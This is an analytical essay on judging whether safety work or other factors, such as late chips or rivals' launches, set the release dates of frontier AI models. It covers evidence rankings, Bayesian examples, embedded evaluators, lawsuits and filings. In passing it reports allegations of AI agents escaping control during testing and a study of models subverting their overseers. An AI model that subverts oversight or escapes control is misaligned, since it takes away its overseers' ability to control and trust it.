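Investors didn't mind in the end, and the shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of the announcement. One day's trading is weak evidence, particularly since rumours of a codebreaking breakthrough had circulated all weekend and buyers may have been responding to those. But executives at both companies will have noticed the contrast with July, when Alphabet's shares fell by nearly 3% on the report that Gemini was late because it wasn't good enough.

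A rising share price makes the delays look like less of a sacrifice, but it doesn't change what caused them. It does make it more tempting to describe future delays as safety delays. A listed company also has a new reason not to invent a safety reason for a delay, since shareholders can sue over false statements. The easiest course for an executive is to tell the truth selectively, mentioning the unfinished safety work and leaving out the chips that hadn't arrived.

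## What evidence would show which work set the date

When safety work is unfinished and chips are late, an executive who mentions only the safety work has told the truth, but listeners still don't know what set the launch date. To find out, they would need to know whether the model would have launched earlier if the safety work had finished earlier.

The best answer says how many weeks the safety work delayed the launch. In the hypothetical example where a repair pushed the launch to week 16, finishing the safety work six weeks sooner would have moved the launch up by only four weeks, because the computers weren't ready until week 12. An investigator needs to know both when the safety work ended and when everything else was ready, and public evidence rarely includes both dates.

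### Eight kinds of evidence, best first

| Evidence | If safety work set the date | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Dated internal schedules showing which tasks depend on which | Safety work ends last, and the launch moves when it runs late | Safety work ends with time to spare, or shrinks to fit a fixed date |
| Minutes of the release decision | Managers have everything else ready and agree to wait | Managers discuss chips, quality or a rival, and the safety results are already in |
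| A finished model that already serves some users but lacks one named safeguard | The wider launch follows within days of the safeguard | The safeguard is ready and the launch still waits, or goes ahead without it |
| A public date, set before a safety finding and then missed | The delay roughly matches the time the repair took | Other work was late too |
| Testimony from staff | People who worked on the launch can name the test or repair that everyone was waiting for | They remember tests that ended early or that managers cut short |
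| Similar models with different safety burdens | The riskier model regularly takes longer to launch | Both take about equally long |
| Launches bunched around rivals' launches | Launches follow the end of safety work, whatever rivals do | Launches cluster around rivals' events, whenever the tests end |
| Company statements after the event | The company gives a safety reason | It gives another reason, or a safety reason that sounds better than the real one |

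The best evidence would be the project schedule, because an investigator could shorten the safety work in it and see whether the launch date moves. The investigator would also need earlier versions, because planners update a schedule as they go and the last version shows each task finishing when it actually did. Meeting minutes, written before managers knew how the public would react, show what they were waiting for, but people who expect lawyers to read their minutes write them carefully. No developer seems to have published either kind of record for a frontier launch. The closest thing is the fallback plan for GPT-4o, which the press reported.

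If a model is already in use, poor performance can't explain a delay in releasing it more widely. A shortage of chips still could, which is why Claude Mythos, the nearest real case, didn't settle whether safety work set the date. The evidence would be much stronger if a company already had enough computers to serve all its customers and had switched off only the feature that lacked a safeguard.

When a company misses a launch date it announced publicly, the original plan is on record, so nobody can invent it later. OpenAI's open-weight model of 2025 is the best example. But a company that postpones a launch for safety may also use the extra time to finish other late work, and it has no reason to mention this.

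A launch manager's testimony would be nearly as useful as the minutes if it named the last unfinished task and gave dates. Testimony ranks much lower here because few of the people who have spoken so far managed launches, and they have mostly described a general pattern rather than a particular launch.

Comparisons between models are hard to interpret because the riskier model is usually also the larger one. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had the worse safety results, but Sol was also cheaper to run. A better comparison would be between two releases of one model that differ only in their safeguards.

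Given enough launches, a developer's habit of launching just before its rivals can show that rivals affect its timing. Suppose rivals hold ten big launches a year, on ten of about 250 working days. A launch date picked at random has a 4% chance of falling on the working day before one of them. If a developer picked ten launch dates at random, four or more would fall on such days less than once in 2,000 tries. Even if a developer's launches did follow this pattern, we wouldn't know whether it had cut its tests short to make the date or had finished them a week earlier and waited for a good day.

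### How much a statement or a record should change our minds

We can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. As an example with invented numbers, suppose we start at even odds that safety work set a particular launch date, and then the company announces a "safety delay". A company might make that announcement 80% of the time when safety work did set the date and 40% of the time when it didn't, since the explanation is flattering either way. Out of 200 launches, 100 of each kind, we would hear the announcement 80 times when it was true and 40 times when it was false. Since 80 of those 120 announcements are true, the probability that safety work set the date rises from a half to two thirds.

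Now suppose someone instead finds a dated internal record showing that the computers and the product were ready and the launch was waiting for a safeguard. Such a record might turn up 80% of the time if safety work set the date, but only 5% of the time if it didn't, because a manager would have had to misunderstand or falsify the schedule. We would find one for 80 of the hundred launches where safety work set the date and five of the hundred where it didn't, so the probability that safety work set the date rises to 80 out of 85, or about 94%.

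| Evidence | Likely if safety set the date | Likely if it did not | Probability, starting from 50% | Probability, starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Safety delay" statement | 80% | 40% | 67% | 40% |
| No such statement | 20% | 60% | 25% | 10% |
| Dated internal record | 80% | 5% | 94% | 84% |

The last column is for someone who thinks safety work sets the date in only a quarter of launches. For that person, the safety explanation is still less than 50% likely given a company's statement, but very likely given the record.

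The statement and the record are equally likely to appear when safety work set the date, but they differ in how often they would appear when it didn't. That rate can change. If companies gave false or half-true safety explanations 60% of the time instead of 40%, the statement would raise the probability that safety work set the date only from 50% to 57%.

The statement also adds little once we have the record, because whoever wrote it had probably seen the record. If the two were independent, together they would give odds of 32 to one, or 97%. Five safety statements from one company aren't independent either, because they may all reflect a habit of attributing delays to safety.

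### Ways to misread the evidence

If the safety tests end in week 12, the same week that the computers are ready, the two set the launch date together. Only speeding up both would have moved the launch, so considering each one separately would wrongly suggest that neither set the date. Ties like this are probably common because people use the time they have. A safety team that expects the computers in week 12 will find another week of worthwhile tests to run. An investigator should ask which tests the team would have dropped if the computers had come early.

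Companies can also simplify their reasons when they explain a decision afterwards. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives a example of similar simplification, though not about launch dates. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the same report, which the evaluator METR read, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it would have left readers more certain than Anthropic was. An announcement of a safety delay could similarly omit that managers thought the chips might be late anyway.

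Some delays never become public. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August report included an unreleased "Model 2", which scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suggests that Model 2 might be specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to help other developers catch up. We can't tell whether safety work delayed it or whether anyone planned to launch it.

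A company's silence about safety delays is therefore hard to interpret. In the table, silence lowers the probability that safety work set the date from 50% to 25%, but only because the hypothetical company announces most of its safety delays. If it announced a safety delay for 20% of the launches where safety work set the date and 10% of the others, silence would lower the probability only to 47%.

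Planners may also have allowed time for safety problems that never arose. Suppose the release candidate is due in week 8 and they expect safety work, including a repair, to take five weeks, so they schedule the launch for week 13. The tests find nothing and end in week 11. The computers are ready in week 12, but the company has told its customers week 13 and keeps to that date. The project log will show two weeks of slack in the safety work, yet the launch is a week later than it would have been if nobody had allowed for a repair. Only the first version of the schedule, with the planners' reasons, would reveal this.

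### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with roughly an employee's access, are best placed to see such records. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to hosting them and compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Amodei wants companies to take adequate time to make their models safe and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. To confirm this for a launch, an evaluator would need to see much the same dates as someone investigating what determined the launch's timing.

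Six METR researchers now have this access at Anthropic. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that they have company laptops, office space and about the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

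The redactions can still be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information that could help other developers.

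Similar redactions would make it difficult to explain a launch date. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives information about computing power as an example of what is too commercially sensitive to publish. So METR might be able to report when the safety tests ended but not when the chips arrived, and readers would need both dates. METR could perhaps avoid the problem by publishing only the order of events and the time between them, for example that the misuse classifier was ready nine days after the computers were.

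British MPs have been trying to see more of the evidence behind METR's report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, told a House of Commons committee on 4 December that the company wouldn't provide the unredacted version, and accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Even if the committee gets one, it may find nothing on launches, because the report is about the speed of research.

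OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman pledged in September. Each assessor gets what its own evaluation needs, which may include saved versions of models, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers. One of them, Apollo Research, can't publish anything it learns from those conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to attest. This rule would matter a lot to an investigation of launch dates, because managers may have discussed the real reason for a date only in conversation.

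Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the people controlling them, and whether anyone would notice. The team's assignment doesn't include launch dates. METR intended the exercise behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* to be repeated periodically instead of before each release. A periodic schedule suits dangers that arise inside a company, but evaluators may be studying something else when managers choose a launch date.

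Nobody in these programmes appears to have published a finding about what set a launch date, though they could do so without changing their methods much. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims, and one such claim could be "safety work delayed this launch by three weeks". In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries about relying on evaluators' verdicts, partly because companies seldom make claims about risk that anyone can cleanly check, and wants the evidence itself published. That objection is strong for claims that a model won't escape human control, which nobody knows how to measure well, but weaker for claims about launch dates, which an evaluator can mostly check by comparing dates.

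Embedded evaluators can also arrive early. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version shortly before release. By then the company has usually picked a date. An evaluator who had been there for months could write down the planned date before the test results came in and see whether it changed afterwards.

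### Courts

Courts can force companies to produce documents, but only those that bear on the case. Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI went to a three-week trial in spring 2026 and made public private text messages, emails and the journal of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* quotes the judge warning lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". Musk claimed that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, so neither side needed to show why a model launched on a particular day. The trial produced sworn testimony about the early GPT-4 test in India and OpenAI's shift towards products, but apparently no launch schedule. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, so more disclosures from this case seem unlikely.

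California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November over how it develops and tests models, particularly the July attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it has made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with such behaviour, and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has found (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

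If the state's figures are right, official investigators learned of about three times as many incidents as the public did. They might also learn more than the public about launches, although the suit isn't about release dates. Lawyers asking how OpenAI responded to the attack could reasonably request records of its decisions about GPT-6 Astra, which might include the launch date OpenAI originally had in mind. So far the case has produced no public information about this.

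Other lawsuits are more directly about timing. CoastTV's *OpenAI Lawsuit* reports that Florida, which sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, alleges that they put speed to market ahead of users' safety and disregarded repeated warnings. Seven suits filed in California in 2025 claim that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). To prove this, the plaintiffs would want the schedules and minutes at the top of the ranking. These are still allegations, and plaintiffs will look for launches that came too soon, while OpenAI's lawyers have an incentive to look for launches that were delayed for safety. Evidence from both sides might therefore give a fairly complete picture, if the court doesn't seal it.

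### Securities filings and safety reports

A company that sells shares to the public has to tell investors about serious risks to its business. Anthropic filed its prospectus before it announced the November delays, and the prospectus doesn't seem to settle what set any of the disputed launch dates. Prospectuses usually describe risks in general terms, such as that safety problems could delay a product, and a company may reasonably decide that a two-week delay is too small to matter to investors. A later quarterly report could be more useful if Anthropic had to explain why revenue fell short. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reported in June that OpenAI was also preparing to file for a listing.

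Safety reports bear more directly on individual launches. Some include the dates of outside tests, but to tell which work set the launch date, we also need to know when the computers were ready. The same is true of legally required reports. In February, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). As with the company's own rules, we would learn more about the launch date from a proven breach than from a finding that OpenAI had complied.

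Governments can also ask. On 30 November a British member of Parliament asked whether the foreign secretary had discussed Anthropic's pause in releases with US counterparts. The reply, in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), mentions a G7 meeting and the British AI Security Institute's testing of new models, but gives no information about the pause.

### What a developer could publish

Developers already have the dates that would answer the question. Most of them would be of little use to a competitor six months after a launch, and they would fit on one page of a system card:

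- The planned launch date on the day the company chose its release candidate, lodged with an outside evaluator at the time so that nobody can revise it later.
- Every later change to that date, with the reason that managers recorded when they made it.
- The days on which safety testing started and ended, and the same for any repair and retest.
- The day each required safeguard was ready for use.
- The day the company had enough computers to serve the model, or at least whether this came before or after the safety work ended.
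- The day the chief executive approved the release, and the last task that anyone was still waiting for.
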